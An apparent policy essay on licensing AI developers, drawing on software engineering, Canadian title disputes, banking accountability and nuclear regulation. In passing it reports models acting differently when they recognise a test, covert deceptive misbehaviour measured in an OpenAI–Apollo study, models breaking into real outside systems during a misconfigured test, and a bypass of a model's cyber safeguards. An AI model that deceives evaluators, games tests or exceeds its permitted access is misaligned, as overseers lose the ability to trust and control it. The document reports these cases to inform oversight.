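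Doctors can be held accountable through the loss of their licence or a malpractice suit. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the main professional societies in computing, could only expel a member, who could then carry on working. Its code of ethics seems to have had little effect by itself. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, 2022) describes an experiment that put ethical dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. The experimenters found no evidence that the ACM code influenced their decisions. In interviews at three Finnish health start-ups, one interviewee said responsibility meant keeping the project on schedule. Three firms are a small sample, but Mittelstadt cites a broader meta-analysis which also found that a code changes behaviour only when an organisation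 builds it into its culture and enforces it.

Mittelstadt's paper recommends licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, although it is easy to mistake for an argument against licensing. One reason it gives is that governments already license many of the people whose work these systems replace. Corrêa and colleagues ask whom anyone could hold to the standards without a regulated profession. On this view, professional status would create some of the missing conditions, so it makes little sense to demand them in advance.

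### Professions that did not wait

Doctors formed a profession before their knowledge had matured. In the mid-1800s, according to Sharma, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and trained surgeons who dropped their instruments picked them up and carried on operating. A wave of malpractice suits and public contempt pushed the profession to seek compulsory licences. Medical schools lengthened their courses, hired full-time professors and began to teach basic science, including the new subject of bacteriology. Accountants also began with loose common principles, and tightened their standards after lax accounting hurt investors in financial crises.

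Sharma uses this history to argue against Bryan Choi, a legal scholar who doubts that courts should hold AI engineers to a professional standard of care while the field is so new and its standards so unsettled. Sharma sees both conditions as reasons to professionalise, because licensing would force the field to mature. No profession has complete standards, and doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. Sharma therefore considers a minimum standard that rules out the worst practice to be enough.

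There is good evidence that parts of AI could support such a minimum standard. In 2020, developers built hundreds of tools to diagnose Covid-19 or predict its course, some within four weeks. Sharma cites a review that found none of 62 models for reading chest scans fit for clinical use, and reports that researchers kept finding basic errors in how developers had trained or tested such tools. An examiner could fail work with errors like these without having a complete theory of machine learning.

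The history is less convincing evidence that licensing produces knowledge. Bacteriology came from laboratories, and licensing boards helped by making schools teach it. Illinois could turn away graduates of the worst medical schools because better ones existed for comparison. In a field without better practices for comparison, a board might require everyone to learn the current mistakes. Courts could make this worse because they judge professionals by the customs of their field. Sharma welcomes this standard because it protects careful engineers and leaves room for responsible minority views. But if a few firms set the customs, they would largely decide what counts as their own negligence.

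So the reply to Mittelstadt works for only some parts of the test. A legislature can at any time create a duty to the public and a tribunal to enforce it. It can also encourage research and require universities to teach the results, but it cannot create a reliable method by passing a law.

### Texas licenses software engineers

Software engineers had this argument a generation earlier. Texas had required an engineering licence to use "engineer" as a professional title since 1937. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers made Texas the first state to license software engineers specifically. Opponents brought a bill in 1999 that would have halted the scheme and legalised company credentials such as "Microsoft Certified System Engineer", but it died in committee.

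No software examination existed yet, so the board relied on a waiver it offered in every branch of engineering. Applicants with at least 12 or 16 years' experience, depending on their degree, could skip the examinations if they had more endorsements than usual from licensed engineers and accepted closer scrutiny. By May 2002, only 44 people held a current licence with software as their specialty, though they included academics and employees of IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments.

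The ACM opposed licensing software engineers, for reasons given in *ACM's Position on the Licensing of Software Engineers* (White and Simons, 2002). It had worked since 1993 with the Computer Society of the IEEE, the main association of electrical engineers, to develop software engineering as a profession. Their joint projects included a code of ethics, a curriculum and a written body of knowledge. Then the Texas engineering licensing board asked the two societies to help define what a licensing examination should test. In May 1999 the ACM's council declared licensing premature and unlikely to solve the problems of software quality and reliability. In June 2000 the ACM left the societies' joint committee, which it thought had become too involved in promoting licensing.

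The ACM's council opposed licensing software engineers for two reasons. First, they could get a licence only by becoming Professional Engineers, and all candidates for that title faced questions on subjects such as fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would take study time from more relevant subjects. Second, the public would read a licence as an authoritative statement that its holder could produce consistently reliable software, and the council thought the field too immature to give that assurance. The council did not object to software engineering becoming a profession, which it thought did not require licences. The ACM was hardly a neutral judge, because its members would have borne the cost of licensing. But an association that cared only about its members' incomes might have welcomed licensing as a way to keep out competitors.

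In *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing*, two Houston professors who had been sceptical of licensing from the start looked back on it after four years. They had feared that it would stifle new teaching by forcing universities to seek accreditation for their courses, and that it would stop leading researchers from advising companies. Neither happened, because licensing had practically no effect, although the university did rename its software engineering course "software construction". No student had asked the professors about licensing, and their former students in Texas software companies hardly noticed it.

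The professors also explained why software might differ from bridges. Civil engineers often sell their services directly to governments and the public, who need licences to know whom to trust. Companies develop most software, including most of the software on which public safety depends, and they also hire the independent developers. These companies have the resources to recognise a charlatan. This explains well why buyers did not ask for licensed engineers, but buyers' ability to judge developers does not protect third parties.

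### An examination with few candidates

The IEEE continued the project after the ACM left. NCEES, the council that writes licensing exams for American engineers, developed a software exam with IEEE-USA as co-sponsor and help from the Texas board. There seemed to be demand for it, since two-thirds of the software engineers working in industry in an IEEE Computer Society survey had supported a licensing exam.

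NCEES first offered the exam in 2013. When it announced in 2018 that it would withdraw the exam, 81 people had taken it in five sittings, an average of about 16 per sitting, and 19 had registered for April 2018. NCEES's policy is to review any exam that draws fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. The last sitting was in April 2019.

The general engineering examination, which candidates had to pass before taking the software paper, was part of the problem, as the ACM had predicted. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, wrote that many competent software engineers did not have the background for it, and recommended that those who had it should take the computer engineering paper, which covers software design, security and operating systems alongside hardware. That route remained open after 2019, but it suits people who build embedded systems better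 than people who write software for a bank.

### Canada's fight over a title

Canadian regulators have gone to court over the use of "engineer" and "engineering". *The Future of Software Engineering in Canada* (Cholewinski, 1997) reported that the national council of engineering regulators sued Memorial University of Newfoundland in 1997 for using the term "software engineering" for a science degree outside its engineering department. The university later dropped the term, according to ITBusiness.ca. In 2004 a Quebec court found Microsoft guilty of breaking the province's professional code with its "Certified Systems Engineer" title (*Quebec Order of Engineers wins legal battle with Microsoft*, Canadian Consulting Engineer, 2004). Microsoft lost its appeal in 2005. But an Alberta court had recently ruled for an Apple-certified systems engineer whom a provincial association had sued in a similar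 dispute.

Alberta was also where the regulators suffered their worst defeat. The province's engineering regulator, APEGA, asked a court to stop two technology companies from calling unlicensed employees software engineers: Jobber, an Edmonton firm that makes business software, and the stock-image company Getty Images, which operated there as iStock. *Engineering regulators stand firm as ‘software engineer’ spat* (Snyder, 2024) describes the political campaign that followed. In 2022 Jobber's chief executive threatened to move the company's headquarters out of the province. A lobby group and 30 executives wrote to the premier that the dispute was making it hard to hire.

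The regulator, APEGA, lost in court and in the legislature within a month. On 9 November 2023 Justice Little refused the injunction after finding that the employees were not practising engineering as the law defined it. Global News reported another reason, that the companies used the title in job advertisements and résumés and not to solicit work from the public. On 7 December an amendment letting unlicensed people call themselves software engineers came into force. APEGA appealed the next day, and the Court of Appeal dismissed the case as moot in 2024, according to Mondaq's *Eye On Regulation* (2024).

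Alberta's rules changed less than the companies' victory suggests. Nagendran (2023), then APEGA's chief executive, told members in *Notification of Changes to the Engineering and Geoscience Professions Act* that people who practise engineering in the technology industry still need a licence, and firms that provide engineering services still need a permit. Nagendran blamed the change on industry lobbying. The regulator had offered a compromise in which unlicensed people would add "non-registered" to the title. APEGA (2024) later welcomed the appeal court's view that some of the judge's broader remarks set no precedent, which left "software engineer" as the only exempt title.

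Other provinces have kept their restrictions. In April 2024 a Toronto data company said Ontario's regulator had given it 15 days to remove the word "engineer" from its website, and the province told Snyder it had no plans to change its law. British Columbia's regulator began enforcing its title rules against registered firms in January 2026, as Engineers and Geoscientists BC's *Enforcement of Title for Firms Starts January 1* (2025) had announced. But a rule about titles does little for safety if a company can comply by calling the same employee a "software specialist", one of the alternatives that Engineers Canada's *Use of professional title and designations* suggests.

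### Why licensing did not take hold

Hadley (2022), in *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, blames the American failure on limited interest outside Texas, broad exemptions even within Texas, and weak enforcement. Hadley concludes that the prospects for licensing AI developers are poor. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of Sharma's proposal but also doubted that it was feasible.

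Hadley's causes are closely connected. People take a licensing examination when they need to pass it to do the job, or when employers pay more to those who have passed. Most software developers could keep their jobs without a licence, and employers who could judge skill for themselves had no reason to ask for one. The survey had asked engineers whether an examination should exist. They could say yes without committing to take it, and many who did probably meant it for other people.

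Lack of agreed knowledge was less of an obstacle to licensing than the ACM expected. By 2013 there was enough agreement to write an examination, but very few people took it. A field can therefore meet the knowledge requirement and still fail to become a licensed profession. The low uptake does not prove the ACM wrong about quality, because too few people held the licence for anyone to measure its effect on software.

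Enforcement failed in different ways in the United States and Canada. American boards made little effort to stop unlicensed work. Canadian regulators tried, but they concentrated on job titles, partly because the work was hard to define. Engineers Canada concedes that regulating software engineering practice has been difficult because so much ordinary software development overlaps with it. Employers could object to the title restrictions by arguing, with some justification, that the title was used all over the world.

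Hadley's pessimism about AI is therefore only partly justified. The precedent is strong evidence against an optional licence, or one that protects a job title. It is weak evidence about a licence that a firm's staff must hold before they may train or release a frontier model, because nobody tried the equivalent for software. There are also far fewer frontier developers than software companies, and they are much easier to find. But Jobber won with less political influence than these developers have.

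### Scoring frontier AI development

Mittelstadt was writing about everything called AI, from insurance software to policing. Frontier development is a narrower field, and its scores are somewhat better.

| Part of the test | Frontier AI in late 2026 | Where the missing part could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed knowledge | Partly met: common tests and known errors, but no reliable way to show that a model is safe | Research and shared records of failures |
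| Shared aim | Partly met: firms agree on dangers to avoid, not on how much risk to accept | A regulator or legislature that sets the limits |
| Someone to whom duties are owed | Mostly unmet | Legislation |
| Methods that turn principles into practice | Partly met: training changes behaviour, but developers cannot be sure how deeply | Research, with independent checks |
| Accountability | Partly met for firms, unmet for individuals | Legislation |

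Knowledge is the hardest gap to close. The first International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned and Yoshua Bengio chaired, said in January 2025 that evaluators relied mainly on spot checks of a model in particular situations. These often missed hazards because the tests differed from real use. The second edition, in February 2026, said reliable testing before release had become harder because models could more often distinguish a test from real deployment. AI evaluators have no test as dependable as an engineer's load test, which is reliable because a bridge behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected.

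Developers and outside evaluators share a good deal of practical knowledge. They know which dangerous capabilities to look for and how to attack a model's safeguards, and they know that failing to find a capability does not prove its absence. A licensing exam could test this knowledge. But Sharma, who favours licensing, calls the existing American standards for AI "threadbare" compared with psychiatry's diagnostic manual, which took thousands of experts six years to prepare. Sharma also finds that very few AI degrees require a course in safety, security or ethics. The ACM's objection about false assurance is stronger for AI than it was for software in 1999, because the public might take a licensed developer's approval to mean that a model will not deceive anyone or help build a weapon.

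Mittelstadt's claim that designers could not put particular values into a system is out of date. Developers now write down how a model should behave and train it on the document. In September 2025 OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published an experiment in which they trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert misbehaviour in tests of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The researchers also found that models misbehaved less when they recognised a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. Designers therefore still struggle, as Mittelstadt claimed, to tell how far a system reflects the values they tried to put into it.

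Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report. The frameworks suggest some shared aims, since they cover many of the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But each company still decides for itself how much evidence of danger should delay a release. Mittelstadt's warning that agreement on principles can hide disagreement about practice applies well to these frameworks.

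AI development still has no counterpart to the patient in medicine. Anthropic and OpenAI are now public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This is more than Mittelstadt found in 2019. But under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance, so a person harmed by a model cannot. To close that gap, a statute would have to let someone act on the public's behalf.

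Accountability has changed most for firms. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Neither law requires individual researchers to hold a licence, so an engineer whom the ACM expelled for recklessness could still work at another laboratory.

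These scores support duties of conduct, but not an exclusive licence based on an examination in how to make frontier models safe, because examiners could not yet say what a safe developer must know. A legislature could already require researchers to report failed tests honestly, keep proper records and refuse to mislead regulators, since researchers can do all of this without a settled theory of alignment. Certification could cover the practical knowledge that evaluators already share, but a regulator or major customer would need to ask for it. Hadley found that the AI ethics certificates available in 2022 had attracted little interest.

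The case for a full licence would be much stronger if independent teams who tested the same model usually reached the same verdict, and if their verdicts predicted what went wrong after release. A government could collect that evidence by requiring developers to give several evaluators access to each new model and comparing their verdicts with later incident reports.

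## Choosing whom to license and for what work

Once a legislature has chosen duties that AI developers can meet, it has to decide whom or what to license. It could license every AI engineer, a few named officers, the firm, each model, or the outside assessors who check a developer's safety claims. Frontier developers make some of their riskiest decisions long before a product reaches the public, and a licence given to the wrong person or thing could fail to cover those decisions at all.

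### Every AI engineer

Sharma offers the fullest plan for licensing individuals. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a federal board. The board would be federal because AI products cross state lines too easily for separate state boards to regulate them consistently. It would include lay members, and Sharma suggests appointing equal numbers of people who practise AI engineering and people who do not.

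The board would first have to decide what counts as AI engineering. Sharma says that training a model definitely counts and configuring one probably does, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model should. The board could revise its definition and create tiers of licence, much as nurse practitioners were allowed to take over some of physicians' work. Candidates would have to complete standardised training, including courses on safety, security and ethics, and show that they were competent. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards for different uses of AI and open them to public scrutiny.

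Disciplinary tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could impose penalties ranging from extra training to loss of the licence. A separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the standards in case engineers were too lenient with each other. Engineers would also face malpractice suits. Sharma expects employers to pay for engineers' insurance, as hospitals do for doctors, which would give firms a reason not to push staff into careless work. If the standards required engineers to record their decisions, an injured person could more easily show where the mistake occurred.

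Large teams make it hard to say who was at fault, and Sharma takes a solution from structural engineering. In 1981 a walkway in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. An engineer who had approved an unsafe design change argued that each engineer answered only for his own part of the work. The conduct committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers held instead that the engineer who sealed the final design was responsible for all of it. Sharma would likewise make whoever gives final approval to an AI product responsible for everything from the choice of data to red-teaming.

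Making one person answer for the whole product is a good rule, but it weakens the case for licensing everyone else, because the public gets much of the benefit by licensing that person. Licensing the rest of the team would still give each member a credential to lose and a duty to report bad work. But it would also require many thousands of people, most of whom never work on a frontier model, to take an examination.

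Sharma's exemption for research is a more serious problem at the frontier. Academic researchers and contributors to open-source projects would not need a licence, because they do not build systems for public use. Sharma compares them to physicians who study new treatments in a laboratory, which does not count as practising medicine. The exemption is sensible for most AI work, since a student who trains a small model endangers nobody. But a frontier developer could describe much of its work before release as research, and some of the worst risks arise during that period.

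Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of a developer that trains a powerful model on a poorly secured computing cluster, where a rival country promptly steals it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that if models come to deceive their developers, the tendency will probably appear during training. A firm may also use a model internally, to trade on financial markets or to build its successor, without selling it. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between July and September 2026 in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Under Sharma's exemption, the staff who ran those tests might not have needed a licence.

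Biology is a better comparison than medicine. In the United States, a laboratory that works with anthrax must register with the Federal Select Agent Program, and the FBI screens each person who will have access. These rules apply because the material is dangerous, whether or not the laboratory treats patients or sells anything. An AI statute could similarly base its licensing requirement on the scale or capability of the models that people work on. It would exempt university groups with small models and most open-source contributors, but cover a frontier developer's research staff.

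### A few named officers

A cheaper approach is to license only the people who approve the work. Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020), in *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, suggested a new regulated profession, the "AI architect", whose members would certify AI products much as a chartered civil engineer certifies a structure. NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) developed the idea in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI*. Members of a statutory profession answer to a regulator and the courts under legislation. The law would require an architect to sign off certain AI systems at set points in their development and use. Other developers would need no licence, but only architects could use the title.

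The architect would check the data, make sure the team followed good practice, and vouch for the firm's explanations of its model's decisions. NiFhaolain and colleagues worry that firms will otherwise give convenient explanations, for example to protect their intellectual property or to disguise a bank employee's bad reasons for refusing loans. Vouching honestly for explanations would be hard with frontier models, because even their developers only partly understand how they reach an answer.

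A regulator could strike off a negligent architect, and anyone harmed could sue. Compulsory insurance would ensure there was money for damages. NiFhaolain and colleagues counted 229 regulated professions in Ireland, using a European database. Of these, 69 must carry such insurance, all in work that affects people's health, safety or rights. Insurance would suit an architect who approves a hospital's diagnostic tool. It is less promising for frontier models, because insurers have no record of losses from a model that helps someone build a weapon, and no individual's policy could cover the damage such a weapon might cause.

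They would introduce the profession gradually. Governments could first require an architect's approval for the AI systems they buy, then compare projects with and without an architect to see whether architects reduced human rights breaches. Few established professions have faced such a test. There are too few frontier projects for the same comparison to show much about them.

Britain already makes senior people in finance individually accountable. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that top bankers had escaped blame for failures by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016 and now covers most of the financial sector. A bank's chief executive and chief risk officer, for example, need a regulator's approval before they take the job.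 Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of who is responsible for what. Regulators can punish a manager if the bank breaks a rule in his or her area, but they must prove that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The firm itself must confirm every year that less senior staff who could still do significant harm are fit for their jobs. The regime calls this "certification", but it is a compulsory check, not a voluntary credential. Regulators therefore vet a few people closely and leave the firm to vet many more.

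Regulators have used the regime against a technology executive. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and disrupted its branches and online banking. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 one of them, the Prudential Regulation Authority, also fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that the bank managed its supplier properly. Regulators could hold an executive responsible for a technical failure without licensing any programmers, although it took five years and such cases have been rare. In the authority's own 2020 review, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed said that the regime had improved individual behaviour, but firms have a reason to give their regulator a favourable answer.

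Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, proposes something similar for AI as part of a plan for a supervised SRO. Each developer would appoint safety officers, and those who sign off the required evaluations could need a licence from the SRO. They would sit on a committee drawn from all the firms, which could alert the SRO's board to new risks. Thomas hopes the SRO would become their professional body, like those of actuaries and attorneys.

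Thomas's licence would remain valid when its holder changed employers, whereas a British banker who changes firms needs a new approval. A portable licence gives a safety officer a career that does not depend on one company. Approval for a specific post lets the regulator check whether the person has the authority and staff to do the job. An AI scheme could require both a portable licence and the regulator's approval of each appointment.

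However, a safety officer may have no say in whether the firm releases a model. The officer could conduct the tests properly and report a serious danger, and the chief executive could still release the model. If regulators license only the officer, the firm can blame the officer for the chief executive's decision. British financial regulators avoid this problem by requiring the chief executive to be approved too. A frontier scheme should cover the executives who can order a training run or a release, as well as the people who vouch for the tests.

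### The firm and its models

Licensing AI firms and models was a mainstream proposal in Washington in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a bipartisan framework that included licences for advanced models. Smith explained how a regulator could divide such a scheme into stages. Microsoft might need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to deploy it. The conditions would include protection against theft, tests at intervals during training, and monitoring after release.

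Smith wanted developers to show that a model behaved safely before receiving a licence to deploy it, while acknowledging that the science of evaluation was in its infancy. That condition is still the hardest to administer. Congress enacted none of these proposals. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to submit reports but not to obtain a licence, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

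Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should identify large developers rather than particular models. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That same month, OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gives better answers when given more computing time per question. A small version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding even though it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

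Even measuring the training computation is difficult. A legislature would have to decide whether to count the computation that a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat part of a failed run. A regulated model could also find a training method that needs less computation, and the developer could use it to build a model that falls below the threshold and escapes regulation, even if it is more dangerous than the regulated one. A legislature could instead regulate models that show dangerous behaviour, but developers would then have a reason not to look for it.

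One proposal is to regulate firms rather than individual models, for example by covering any firm that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The argument is that regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's later conduct rarely makes a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory, whereas a bank's mismanagement can make a safe financial product risky overnight. On this view, frontier AI is closer to banking, since a model's safety depends on how the developer guards it, which other models it works with, and how quickly staff respond to new attacks. A developer could report regularly on everything it was training, storing or deploying, and nobody would need to decide when an updated model had become a new one.

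A developer might try to stay under the limit by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look behind such arrangements in banking and labour law, and that with so few frontier firms any attempt would be obvious. They concede that they have no very good answer to the danger that smaller firms will eventually build models capable of helping a terrorist. Thomas would use the threshold of 10^26 operations for now, but let the government supervisor replace it with a capability test and designate firms that were plainly evading the rules.

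Ball and Ramakrishnan do not specify what a covered firm should have to do, and the requirements need not include a licence. Requiring one would also let the regulator stop the firm's work. That power is hard to use against a developer with hundreds of millions of users, because closing its services would punish customers who did nothing wrong. A usable licence would have separate parts, so that the regulator could suspend new training runs while existing products kept working.

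In 2026 the US government took control over the release of some models without a licensing statute. Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, set up a voluntary review. According to the Federation of American Scientists, developers could submit models for review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of Anthropic's newest model.

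According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply and could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Anthropic said other models on the market could already do the same things. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees, so it restricted who could work on the models as well as who could use them.

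The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July. The company had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models, report malicious activity and restrict Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received clearance for a broad launch in July. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

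Critics with different politics called this licensing. On the right, a post in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) series described the June order as a de facto involuntary licensing regime. On the left, Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argued that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. His *The Many Open Questions* (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, used the same label.

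The label fairly describes the effect, since a developer would now be unwise to release a frontier model against the government's wishes. But a proper licence has known conditions that an applicant can meet by reasonable study, as the Supreme Court required in *Dent*, and this framework is secret. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how a statutory model licence would work. It does support Ball and Ramakrishnan on one point, because most of what Anthropic agreed to concerned the company's future conduct rather than the properties of Fable 5.

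The Atlantic Council article proposes a more orderly process in which the government would publish the capabilities that trigger a review, how severe a problem must be, how much notice a firm gets and how it can appeal. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that already tests frontier models under agreements with developers, would do the reviews, and the Commerce Department could restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days without new evidence. The article also warns that firms may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to enforcement, so the law should not let reviews depend on what firms volunteer.

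### The outside assessor

A government could leave developers unlicensed and instead require reports from qualified outsiders. Britain has done the most to prepare for this. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) sets out how to build a profession of AI assurance, which means checking whether AI systems are trustworthy and reporting the results. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, officials considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the assessment process, and accrediting assessment firms. They decided to begin with individuals. Another law firm, Wiggin (2025), reports that they did so because the market was still too young for general standards that could apply to whole organisations.

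In June 2026, a consortium led by BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, began work on building the AI assurance profession (Computer Weekly, *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*, 2026). In its first year it is to write a voluntary code of ethics, define the skills assessors need, and establish what information they need from the firms they assess. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the industry association techUK says it expects AI auditing to be the first specialism to get a certification scheme. It also says that more than 12,000 people work in AI assurance in Britain, with no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards.

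According to BCS, the consortium is also considering whether certification or registration would be better, and how to treat assessors who work inside the firms they assess. On 1 December 2026 techUK's *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* described the roadmap as well under way. Separately, UKAS, the national accreditation body, is preparing to accredit organisations that certify firms' systems for managing AI against an international standard. BCS has wider ambitions, and in September its deputy president said that the whole AI industry needed to professionalise to give the public confidence in its safety (O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

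None of these measures would stop an unqualified person from selling AI audits. A voluntary credential is a reasonable start while the knowledge is immature, but the software engineering examination failed because almost nobody needed to pass it. The British government could create demand for the credential by accepting only certified assessors' reports when it buys AI systems.

The United States has the opposite problem, because developers have promised to hire auditors before anyone has decided who is qualified. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for independent assessments of frontier developers' controls. It does not define who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. A firm could help design a developer's safety controls and then assess them, or agree to leave the biggest risks out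 of its report. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial ties and independent review of their work. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from such rules.

Desai also notes that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how they can be attacked, while auditors know how to examine a company's controls and records. Few people can do both, so a single licence for "AI auditors" would probably exclude one of the groups needed. Licensing the two specialties separately and requiring teams to cover both would work better. Even a good team can assess only what the developer lets it see, so licensing assessors would have to come with a legal duty on developers to give them access.

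### Nuclear power licenses the plant and its operators

A government can require more than one kind of licence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses each nuclear plant and separately licenses the people who work its controls. Under its long-standing rules, a prospective operator must pass a medical examination, a written examination and an operating test, part of it on a simulator. The licence covers only a named plant and lasts six years, or until the operator leaves the company if that is sooner. Operators must also keep requalifying, in cycles of no more than two years.

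The two licences depend on each other. The plant's licence requires a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift, so a company that cannot keep enough of them cannot run its reactor. The licence also bars the company from letting anyone else work the reactor's controls, except trainees under supervision. Most of the engineers who design and maintain the plant do not need an operator's licence.

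The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows why both are necessary. Licensed operators misunderstood what was happening in the reactor and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. A presidential commission found their training greatly deficient. But operators at a plant in Ohio had made a similar mistake eighteen months earlier, and staff at the reactor's manufacturer who recognised the danger had failed to get a clear warning to other plants. Stricter examinations could have corrected the operators' training but could not have made the manufacturer send that warning.

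Ball and Ramakrishnan mention nuclear regulation as the most intensive thing a government could demand of AI firms, without endorsing it. A lighter version could still link the developer's licence to those of individuals. The developer's licence would require it to have approved people in certain posts, and it could not start a large training run while one of those posts was vacant. The examination is harder to copy, because nuclear examiners know many of the emergencies a reactor can suffer and can rehearse them on a simulator. AI examiners could at least test whether candidates can halt a training run, cut off a model's internet access, or respond to an attempted theft.

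### What work should need a licence

A licensing scheme's scope of practice can leave out much of a profession, as it does in American engineering. Most states exempt engineers who work in industry on their employer's own products or facilities, although the details vary. This industrial exemption is a major reason most American engineers hold no licence. Unlicensed engineers design most cars, aircraft and household appliances. In some of these industries, another regulator makes up for the lack of licensing. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, approves aircraft designs. Frontier AI has no established regulator of that kind.

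An accident in Massachusetts led some legislators to reconsider. On 13 September 2018, a contractor for the utility Columbia Gas was replacing an old cast-iron main in the Merrimack Valley, north of Boston. The sensors that controlled the gas pressure were still attached to the old pipe. When the crew took that pipe out of use, its pressure fell, and the control equipment forced gas into the pipes that still served homes. The fires and explosions killed a teenager, sent more than twenty people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings.

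No licensed professional engineer had approved the plans, and state law exempted utilities from needing that approval. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the accident on the company's weak management of its engineering, including its failure to plan and review the project adequately. The board urged Massachusetts to end the exemption, and on December 31, 2018, the state passed a law requiring a professional engineer to approve gas work that could pose a material risk to public safety. In 2019 the board asked 31 other states to remove similar exemptions for gas projects.

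Congress was less strict. A 2020 pipeline safety law calls for qualified staff to review and certify construction plans, but they can be either licensed engineers or other experts with the necessary knowledge. This may be enough, since the plans lacked a reviewer who knew where the sensors were, and a licensed engineer without that knowledge could have missed the same mistake. The advantage of licensing is that someone outside the company can punish a careless reviewer.

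An AI law that copied the usual engineering statute would exempt nearly everyone at a frontier developer, because they work on their employer's own models. The AI law would have to cover in-house work explicitly. The Massachusetts reform is a good precedent for deciding which work to cover, since it left most of the utility's engineers unlicensed and required approval only where a mistake could endanger the public.

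AI licensing could cover a short list of decisions that only a licensed person may take. The list might include starting a training run above a set scale, letting a new model act with little supervision inside the company, and releasing a model or publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. Signing a safety evaluation and weakening a safeguard would also belong on it. Such a list is easier to enforce than a licence for "AI engineering", which would require regulators to decide whether tasks like cleaning data count. Investigators could check the firm's records to see who approved a decision and whether that person held a licence.

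### When AI agents do the work

Licensing laws rest on the assumption that people do the work or closely supervise those who do, which is now less true of frontier AI development. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the code contributed at the company in September. Daily code output per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Claude models, so the exact share is uncertain, but it clearly rose.

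An AI agent cannot usefully hold a personal licence, because a tribunal cannot threaten its livelihood and a firm can replace it with another copy. Engineering boards already have a rule for work that a licence holder did not do personally. A licensed engineer may seal a subordinate's drawings only after taking "responsible charge" of them, which means directing the work and reviewing it closely enough to answer for it. Boards discipline engineers who stamp other people's plans without doing this.

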